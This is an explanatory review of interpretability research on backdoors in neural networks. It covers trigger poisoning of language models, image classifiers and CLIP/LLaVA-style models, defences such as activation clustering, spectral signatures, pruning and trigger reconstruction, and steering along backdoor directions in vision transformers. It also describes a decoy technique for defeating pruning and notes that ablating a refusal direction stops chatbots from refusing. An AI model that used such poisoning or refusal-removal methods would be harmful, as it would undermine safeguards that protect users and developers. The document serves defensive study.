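# What interpretability has shown about backdoors in language, vision and multimodal models

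## What a backdoor is and what it would take to explain one

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker trains or edits into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network. Researchers who apply it to backdoors want to know where in the network the hidden behaviour is located and how the trigger activates it.

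A network's weights are the values that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights and a given input, so they change with the input. An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the weights, and the trigger then affects the network's output by changing the activations.

In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) gives a simple example for text. A backdoored classifier labels sentences as positive or negative, but if someone inserts the meaningless string "tq" into a positive sentence, the classifier labels it negative. For images, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a classifier of American street signs that recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

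An attacker can use almost any property of the input as the trigger. *ProjLens* (2026), an interpretability study of a model that takes images and text, lists colour patches, random noise and artistic styles among common visual triggers. The output it triggers can be just as varied. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write gibberish or switch from English to German after a trigger phrase.

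### Planting a backdoor and measuring it

The usual method is poisoning, in which the attacker slips examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also describes attackers who control the training procedure or edit a finished model's weights directly. Poisoning needs the least access. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, as Souly and colleagues point out, and outsiders can change what is there. Poisoning also works during fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

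Write $x$ for a clean input, $y$ for the right output, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target. A model $f$ with weights $\theta$ has a working backdoor if, for nearly all inputs,

$$f_\theta(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_\theta(T(x)) = y_t .$$

Training reaches this state by making a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_c}\big[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_p}\big[-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid T(x))\big].$$

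Here $D_c$ is the set of clean examples, $D_p$ is the set of poisoned ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. Each term penalizes the model for giving the wanted output too little probability. The penalty is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.01. The clean term trains the model to give right answers, and the poisoned term trains it to give the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present. Strictly, each term is weighted in proportion to its number of examples. The developer who runs the training may not know that there are two terms, because they see only one dataset and one ordinary loss.

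The loss depends only on outputs, so any arrangement of the weights that makes both terms small will do, and the formula doesn't specify which one training will find. Gu and colleagues sketched the most obvious arrangement. One network performs the normal task, a separate network detects the trigger, and a final layer merges the two and lets the attacker's output through when the trigger is present. An attacker normally can't build this because the user chooses the architecture, so the trigger recogniser has to go into the same weights that perform the normal task. Much of the interpretability work on backdoors is an attempt to find out whether a trained backdoor still resembles this sketch, with an identifiable recogniser and merging point.

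Attackers and defenders measure a backdoor by its effect on the model's outputs, using a few rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. For a language-switching backdoor, it could be the share of triggered prompts after which the model switches to German. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model still behaves correctly. An attacker wants both rates to be high. Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a string that resembles the trigger but isn't identical to it. A low near-trigger accuracy means that the backdoor responds to a broader set of strings than the attacker intended.

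The poisoning rate measures how much of the training data the attacker has altered. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, divides the number of poisoned examples by the total number of training examples, while *ProjLens* divides it by the number of clean ones. If ten poisoned examples are added to a hundred clean ones, the rate is about 9% by the survey's definition and 10% by that of *ProjLens*. Attacks also differ in how they treat labels. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have false labels, such as a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. In a clean-label attack, every label is true. The attacker might put the sticker only on real speed limit signs, so that the network learns to associate the sticker with that label.

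### Inside a transformer

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ does this:

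$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can examine each component's contribution separately.

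The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work side by side. A head copies information from some token positions to others. It computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,(xW_V)\,W_O ,$$

where $d$ is the size of the head's internal vectors and $M$ blocks positions that the head may not use, such as later words. The matrix $A$ holds the attention weights: for each position, how much the head takes from every other position. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it takes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately, by $\sigma(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The intermediate values $\sigma(xW_{\text{in}})$ are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

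In a text backdoor, the trigger sits at one position in the prompt and the attacker's output starts at another, usually later one. MLPs cannot move information between positions, so unless the trigger is the last token, any explanation must include at least one attention head that carries the trigger's effect forward. This holds even if the decisive transformation happens in an MLP before or after that head.

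Transformers can also process images. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and treats the patches as tokens.

### Two designs for images and text

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has separate encoders for images and text. Each ends in a projection into the same space, so images and sentences become vectors with the same number of dimensions and can be compared directly. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. For each batch, training computes the similarity of every image to every caption, raises it for the pairs that belong together and lowers it for the rest. The measure is cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. After training, the text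 "a photo of a cat" lies close to an actual photo of a cat, an example from *Generative Models* (2026). CLIP can then classify an image by comparing its vector with those of several such captions and choosing the nearest.

A backdoor in CLIP's image encoder places the embedding of a triggered image near the attacker's caption instead of the true one, in the space that images and text share. The attack targets the embedding because CLIP doesn't generate text that an attacker could control.

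The other design is the vision-language model (VLM), which answers in words about images. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, describe the common recipe: take a vision encoder, often CLIP's, take a large language model, and connect them with a small bridge. In LLaVA, a widely studied VLM, the bridge is a projector of two layers,

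$$f_{\text{proj}}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

It converts each vector from the vision encoder into one the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these image tokens together with the tokens of the user's question.

A visual trigger thus passes through three networks before it can affect the answer. Developers usually freeze the vision encoder during fine-tuning and update the projector, the language model or both. Poisoned fine-tuning data can change only the networks that the developer updates.

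### The methods

Probing is the most common way to look for a trigger inside a model. A researcher collects a layer's activations from triggered and clean inputs and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell them apart while the model stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on new examples, information about the trigger is present at that layer.

Attention maps and saliency maps are instead meant to show which parts of the input, such as words or image patches, the output draws on. An attention map displays a head's weights $A$, including, for instance, how much weight the other words in a sentence give the trigger. A saliency map uses gradients to score how much the output would respond to a small change in each word or pixel. Neither is a safe guide on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a long dispute over whether attention is enough to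 explain a model. Gradients describe only small changes, so they may be poor predictors of what happens when one removes the trigger altogether.

The logit lens shows which words would score highest if the model's computation ended at a middle layer. It applies the model's own output matrix $W_U$ to the vector at that layer. A researcher might use it on a triggered prompt to look for the layer at which the attacker's words start to score higher. It works only to the extent that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

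Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they don't know in advance what to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the SAE rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, commonly 16 to 128 times the size of the original vector. For an activation $x$, it computes features $a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$, which penalises both bad reconstruction and too many active features. Researchers then look for features that are active on triggered inputs and inactive on clean ones.

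Unlike these methods, ablation changes the model's computation to test whether the behaviour depends on a given component. Researchers set the output of a head or neuron to zero, or to its average value, and measure the effect on ASR and clean accuracy. If the ASR collapses and clean accuracy holds, the component matters to the backdoor in particular. If both collapse, the ablation may have broken the model as a whole.

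Activation patching is more delicate: it swaps an activation from one run of the model into another. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is", where patching shows which internal values make the difference between Rome and Paris. For an activation $o$, a replacement $\tilde{o}$ and an output measure $F$ such as the probability of the attacker's word, the effect is

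$$\Delta F = F(\text{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o).$$

To study a backdoor, researchers can patch activations in either direction between a clean run and a triggered run. Copying a triggered activation into the clean run tests whether it is enough to produce the attacker's output. The reverse patch tests whether the model still produces that output when a clean activation replaces the triggered one.

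Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average on clean ones. This tests whether moving the activations along a single direction can turn the backdoor on without a trigger, or off when a trigger is present.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) of weight changes needs no activations at all, but it does need the model from before the attack as well as after. One subtracts the old weights from the new and splits the difference into ranked directions,

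$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top ,$$

where a larger $\sigma_i$ means a larger share of the change. The researcher can then remove the top one, two or three directions from the weights and test the model again. The question is how few of them the backdoor depends on.

### Three grades of evidence

These methods support claims of very different strength, and it helps to sort the claims into grades.

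1. Decodable. One can read the presence of the trigger from the activations.
2. Used. An intervention shows that the model's output depends on what one has decoded.
3. Explained. A step-by-step account runs from the trigger to the attacker's output.

Information that can be decoded from a model's activations is not necessarily used by the model, a distinction writers easily overlook. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot's refusals. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable there. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because the activations and the refusal might both depend on something earlier in the network.

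A toy version of the "tq" classifier illustrates the gap. Suppose it computes three numbers for each sentence: $a$, which measures how positive the wording is, and $b$ and $c$, which are both 1 if "tq" is present and 0 otherwise. Its score is $a - 10c$, and it answers "positive" when the score is above zero. A cheerful sentence with $a = 2$ scores 2, but adding "tq" lowers the score to $-8$ and makes the answer negative. A probe on $b$ detects the trigger with perfect accuracy, but the score doesn't depend on $b$. Setting $b$ to zero on the triggered sentence therefore leaves the answer negative, while setting $c$ to zero makes it positive again.

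Real networks probably contain many numbers like $b$. Any language model has to represent the words in its input somehow, so a probe for "tq" may succeed even on a clean model that never saw a poisoned example. A sensible control is to train the same probe on such a model. If it does equally well there, its success shows only that the string is in the input. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. Using both also saves compute. Patching takes a separate run of the model for each component tested, so researchers often use faster methods first to draw up a shortlist.

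A successful intervention is not enough to explain a backdoor, and it occasionally misleads researchers about the mechanism. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence, describes cases where patching changes the output through a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose the toy classifier has a fourth number $d$, which is 0 on every real sentence, and the score becomes $a - 10c - 10d$. A researcher patches a clean sentence along a direction that mixes $b$ and $d$ equally. The triggered run differs from the clean one in $b$, but the patch splits that difference between the two numbers, adding 0.5 to each. The 0.5 in $d$ lowers the score from 2 to $-3$ and flips the answer. The researcher could mistake this pathway for the backdoor, even though $d$ is 0 on every triggered sentence. Researchers disagree about how concerning this is, and Sharkey and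 colleagues mention some who contest the finding.

To explain a backdoor, researchers would need to fill in the sketch from *BadNets* for a real network, identifying which components recognise the trigger, which carry the signal to where the output forms, and how it overrides the answer the network would otherwise give there. Such a set of components and connections is called a circuit. The usual checks, as Sharkey and colleagues describe them, are whether the circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour, whether it contains unnecessary parts, and whether anything outside it matters too. A correct account of a backdoor should also predict which inputs similar to the trigger will activate it, before anyone tries them.

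*ProjLens* reports that the mechanisms of multimodal backdoors "remain opaque", even though its researchers had access to every weight and activation of their model. Many studies have shown that the attacks work, with a high ASR on models for text, for images and for both, but explanations of the third grade are rare. Barez and colleagues call the distance between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it the interpretability gap. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues still listed extracting circuits from models that combine images and text as an open problem.

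## Convolutional image classifiers: suspect neurons and reconstructed triggers

Researchers first looked for backdoors inside convolutional image classifiers, the standard design for computer vision in the late 2010s. Later work on transformers borrows from those studies and shares several of their problems. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer's filters combine these maps into larger patterns. Most of these networks also apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. A neuron is therefore either active or exactly zero (dormant). In this literature, "neuron" often means the whole output of one filter. The obvious suspect is a neuron that stays dormant on ordinary images and becomes active when the trigger appears.

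### Trigger neurons in a traffic-sign classifier

Gu and colleagues first backdoored a small classifier of handwritten digits, using one or a few bright pixels in a corner as the trigger. Some filters in its first layer seemed to recognise only the trigger. Their traffic-sign classifier had no such filters. Its triggers were a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Like the signs, they appeared at many sizes and angles in the images. Gu and colleagues suggested that the network builds its trigger detector over several layers, as convolutional networks do for other complex shapes.

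Gu and colleagues compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on triggered ones. In the last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger had no visible effect on the rest.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether these neurons affect the network's output. They imitated a user who downloads the backdoored network for American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones by retraining only the final layers on clean images. The same neurons still responded to the trigger, and the adapted network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. They then multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before the adaptation, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%. With a factor of 100 it fell to 30.8%, so the neurons do influence the output. Accuracy on clean signs also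 fell, to 59.4% at a factor of 100, which suggests that the trigger neurons were less distinct from ordinary ones than the averages indicated. The experiment also can't show that the backdoor needs these neurons, because it amplified them instead of removing them.

### Finding poisoned examples by their activations

Gu and colleagues could compare triggered images with clean ones because they knew the trigger, which a defender usually doesn't. But a defender who has the training set can search it for any poisoned examples, and two methods from 2018 do this using the activations that each example produces in the network.

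In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data, run every training example through it, and record the activations of the last hidden layer. They group these activations by label and analyze each group separately. Independent component analysis, which compresses long vectors into a few independent numbers, reduces each example's activations to ten values. The k-means algorithm then splits the examples into two clusters by distance.

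K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender needs a further test. Training a new network without the suspect cluster and using it to classify that cluster's examples worked best. If most of them get the label they already have, they are probably clean. If most get some other class, they are probably poisoned, and the attacker probably took them from that class. Tests that need less computation use the sizes of the clusters or how well separated they are.

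The method relies on poisoned and clean examples reaching the same label for different reasons. A backdoored network may label a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, but the image still produces stop-sign features, plus whatever the sticker adds, whereas a genuine speed limit sign produces neither. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, and the method separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the network's processing made the difference much clearer. On film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse", accuracy was 100%.

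In a plot of the activations for one set of digits, the poisoned examples lay close to clean examples of their original class. If the original class is still visible in the last hidden layer, the network must override it very late, when the output layer assigns both clusters to the same label. However, this evidence comes from small networks, and from reading activations without changing them.

Later work found cases where the clusters are less distinct. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), do not separate well. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method to triggers that its researchers had discovered in ordinary networks, where nobody had planted them. Sets that contained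 triggered images were indistinguishable from clean sets, and many clean sets scored as more suspicious. Clear separation may therefore depend on the network having trained on poisoned examples.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a single direction. Let $R(x_i)$ be the vector of activations that a late layer produces for example $x_i$, and let $\hat{R}$ be the average of these vectors over all examples with the same label. Singular value decomposition gives the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score,

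$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2 .$$

Suppose 90 clean examples sit at 0 along $v$ and ten poisoned ones at 10. The average is 1, so the clean examples score 1 and the poisoned ones 81. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. To be safe, they remove 1.5 times as many as they think the attacker could have added.

This works if the poisoned examples form a small group far from the rest. Tran and colleagues proved a sufficient condition. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of a label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average vectors of clean and poisoned examples, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, then the scores separate the groups almost completely when

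$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 10% of the examples poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart, and with 1% poisoned, more than 24. The method failed on the raw pixels, but Tran and colleagues expected training to produce large gaps because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so amplifying it helps the network make that prediction.

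In one of their CIFAR-10 attacks, 500 poisoned images made the network label 89.8% of triggered test images as birds. Removing the outliers left seven of the 500, and retraining cut the rate to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. In a weaker attack with 250 poisoned images, 57 remained after removal, too few to reinstall the backdoor. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code. All the attacks tested in that paper succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

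### Removing the dormant neurons

A user who downloads a trained network has no training set to search. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, designed a defence that needs only the network and some clean examples. It builds on the trigger neurons reported in *BadNets*, which they also found in a face recogniser and a speech recogniser. If a backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs, the defender can remove it by deleting those neurons, without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons of the last convolutional layer by average activation, and deletes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far.

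The first neurons that Liu and colleagues deleted were dormant on every input, so removing them changed nothing. Once they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, the ASR fell sharply while clean accuracy held. Clean accuracy started to fall only after further deletions. When they stopped at a loss of about four points of clean accuracy, the ASR had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. This removal test, which *BadNets* lacked, showed that the backdoors depended on neurons that are hardly active on clean inputs.

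According to *SoK* (2023), a systematic evaluation of image backdoors, pruning is based on the idea that some neurons hold the clean task, some hold the backdoor, and the rest hold a mixture. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can put nearly all of both tasks in the same neurons. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, trains the rest on poisoned data, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay dormant. In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered images, and both kinds of image used the same remaining neurons. Pruning this network removed the decoys first, and by the time the ASR fell, clean accuracy was already below 23%.

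They responded by pruning the network and then fine-tuning it on clean examples. Fine-tuning alone often leaves an ordinary backdoor in place, because clean examples don't activate the trigger neurons and so training does little to change their weights. When the backdoor shares its neurons with the normal task, clean examples do activate them, and fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. The table gives the ASR under each defence.

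| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces | with decoys | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | with decoys | 90% | 42% | 37% |

The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because any wrong answer on a triggered sign counts as a success for that attack. The combination worked well as a defence, but the decoy experiment is more informative about how networks store backdoors, because it shows that separate trigger neurons are only one possible arrangement. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active, or through how strongly a neuron responds rather than whether it responds.

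### Reconstructing the trigger

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues started by searching the space of inputs rather than examining neurons. They reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting a network to classify images of every other class as, say, speed limit signs normally requires changing many pixels, but if the network has a backdoor with that target, changing the few pixels the trigger covers is enough.

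They describe a candidate trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta .$$

For each possible target label $y_t$, they look for the smallest mask that sends clean images $x$ to that label,

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| ,$$

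where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. They adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the candidate works on more than 99% of the images.

The result is one mask size per label, and the question is whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues take the median size, compute how far each label lies from it, and take the median of those distances (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). A label's anomaly index is

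$$\frac{\big|\,|m_t| - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}} ,$$

and they flag a label as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For mask sizes of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110, the median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the label with the mask of 20 has an index of about 5.4.

All six backdoored networks had an index above 3, and the clean versions of the same networks were all below 2. The method also raised false alarms, including for 23 uninfected labels in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. Reconstructions of simple square triggers appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the originals. In a digit classifier, for example, the original trigger covered 16 pixels and the reconstructed mask had a size of 12.

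Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed trigger to rank neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the rest to zero. In a classifier of German traffic signs, however, they had to delete close to 30% of the neurons to stop it, which lowered clean accuracy by about five points. They attribute this to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still set off the backdoor after the top ones are gone. In the last convolutional layer, deleting at most 8% of the neurons was enough to stop the attack in all four networks that they had poisoned themselves. The share of a layer that belongs to the backdoor may therefore be 1% or 30%, depending on whether one counts the neurons that are enough to run it or those that must be deleted to stop it.

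A reconstructed trigger can also be effective but misleading. Two of the six networks came from another team, whose attack designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible. The masks reconstructed from these networks were far smaller than the original triggers and sat in a different part of the image. In one of the networks, Wang and colleagues deleted the 30% of neurons that the reconstructed trigger activated most. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so the two triggers produced the same label through partly different neurons.

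The search depends on the trigger being a small, fixed patch that works on images of any class. In the German traffic-sign network, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in 32-by-32 images. A trigger that works on only one source class requires a separate search for every pair of labels, and *SoK* notes that even one search per label can be impractical when there are many classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such methods miss triggers like a change in image style, which has no fixed pixel pattern to reconstruct.

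### Do the tools help people find a backdoor?

The defences above need only flag a label or lower an ASR. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether interpretability tools can show a person what the trigger is. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four used a small patch as the trigger, such as a smiley emoji meant to make the network label any image a bullfrog. Four used a style, such as the texture of jellybeans or elephant skin. The other four used a real object in the scene, such as a fork, which was meant to make the network label the photograph a cicada. The patch and style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images and the object trojans on 31% to 43%.

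Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution and saliency tools on an easy version of the task, in which the images already contained a patch trigger and each tool had to highlight the part of the image responsible for the output. They measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the patch and compared the results with those of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, did so consistently. This is discouraging for backdoor research, because a saliency map on a triggered image is the first thing many people would try.

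The harder task was to find the trigger without any triggered images. The researchers tested nine feature-synthesis tools, seven from earlier work and two new, which generate images that push the network towards a chosen class. They surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine together. For each trojan, participants looked at the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool enabled participants to identify more than 50% of the triggers on average, and none helped them find the style triggers. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. The task was also made easier by giving the tools the class that each trojan targeted.

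Casper and colleagues then turned the benchmark into a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the previous best score of 49% and, separately, identify four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a team led by Yun set a new record by tuning an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Yun's team and another entrant, Nicolson, also identified all four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the other three entries identified three triggers, and the third identified one.

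Both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one, an advantage a defender may not have. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, measures how sensitive a network is to a concept given in words, and picks out concepts that matter to the trojaned network but not to the clean one. Yun's team compared the two networks' predictions. Across the benchmark and the competition, tools have helped people find every patch and object trigger, but style triggers remain hard to find. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted trojans are probably easier to find than ordinary faults, because training ties the trigger strongly to the output.

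### Why "find the bad neurons" works poorly in transformers

Single neurons were already unreliable for finding triggers in convolutional networks. One tool in the 2023 benchmark generated images for the individual internal neurons with the most influence on the target class. These images helped people less than images generated for the class itself. Casper and colleagues think this is probably because networks generally recognise a trigger by a pattern across several neurons, and because many of the neurons inspected have little to do with the trigger.

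The difficulty is greater in a transformer. In a convolutional network, a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the individual neuron is a natural unit. No such function acts on the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices. Leaving aside the rescaling steps, one could rotate the whole stream by a matrix $R$ and adjust the weights to match without changing the outputs, because $(wR^\top)(Rx) = wx$ for any weight vector $w$. Each coordinate would have a new value and would probably no longer detect whatever it seemed to detect before. In the transformer's MLPs, a function does act on each neuron separately, but in many models it is smooth and rarely gives exactly zero. Whether a neuron is "dormant on clean inputs" is then a matter of degree, so Fine-Pruning has no clear starting point.

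A trigger that shifts the residual stream by a vector of length 1, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, would move each coordinate by only 1/64. That change would be easy to miss among the ordinary differences between inputs, and deleting any one coordinate would hardly weaken the backdoor. Removing the activations' component along the vector's direction, however, would erase the shift completely. Tran and colleagues already used a direction when they scored examples along $v$, and their idea has carried over to newer models better than the search for individual neurons. Researchers have since found a linear trigger direction in vision transformers, and *ProjLens* found no dedicated trigger neurons in LLaVA's projector.

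## Vision transformers: a single direction that carries the trigger

A vision transformer classifies an image from a single vector. Besides the image patches, it processes an extra summary token (usually written CLS), which starts out the same for every image. Attention heads copy information from the patches into this token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the token's vector into one score per class, so a trigger can change the label only by changing that vector.

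Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that a single direction in the activations controls the backdoor in most backdoored transformers. They used 12-layer models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. Attackers had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images, which came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet (10, 100 and 200 classes).

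Most of the triggers fall into two groups. Static triggers look the same on every image. BadNet and TrojanNN put a patch in a fixed place, and Blended overlays a faint picture of Hello Kitty on the whole image. Subtle triggers make small changes that depend on the image. WaNet warps the image slightly, SSBA adds a nearly invisible pattern, and BPP reduces the number of colour levels.

### Computing the direction

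Let $x^l$ be the activations of a clean image at layer $l$, and $x_t^l$ those of the same image with the trigger inserted. The backdoor direction is the average difference over $N$ such pairs:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^l - x^l\big).$$

Whatever the two versions of an image share cancels out. Karayalçin and colleagues computed $r^l$ twice, once from the summary token alone and once from all the tokens concatenated.

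The method comes from research on chatbots. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction for refusing requests by taking the difference between average activations. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Karayalçin and colleagues ran the same two tests on backdoors. They added $r^l$ to the activations of clean images and counted how many the model then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted it from the activations of triggered images and measured recovered accuracy, the share the model classified correctly again. They kept one direction per model, taken from the layer where the two results together improved most over the previous layer.

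Across the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%, adding the all-token direction sent an average of 93.7% of clean images to the target class. Subtracting it raised average recovered accuracy from 2.1% to 53.8%. Steering only the summary token was much less effective, with 67.6% of clean images sent to the target class and a recovered accuracy of 21.3%. These experiments used an untuned steering strength and steered one layer at a time, so better settings might have had a larger effect.

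### Removing the direction from the weights

The stronger test is a permanent edit. Let $\hat r$ be the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and $W$ any matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W .$$

The product $\hat r^\top W$ measures how much each column of $W$ writes along $\hat r$, and the edit subtracts that component. This is called weight orthogonalisation because what remains of each column is at right angles to $\hat r$. Karayalçin and colleagues applied it to the patch-embedding layer and to the output matrices of every attention and MLP block, so that none of these matrices can write along $\hat r$.

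A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a component receives two numbers, $s$ for the content of the image and $t$ for the amount of trigger, and writes

$$W\begin{pmatrix} s\\ t\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

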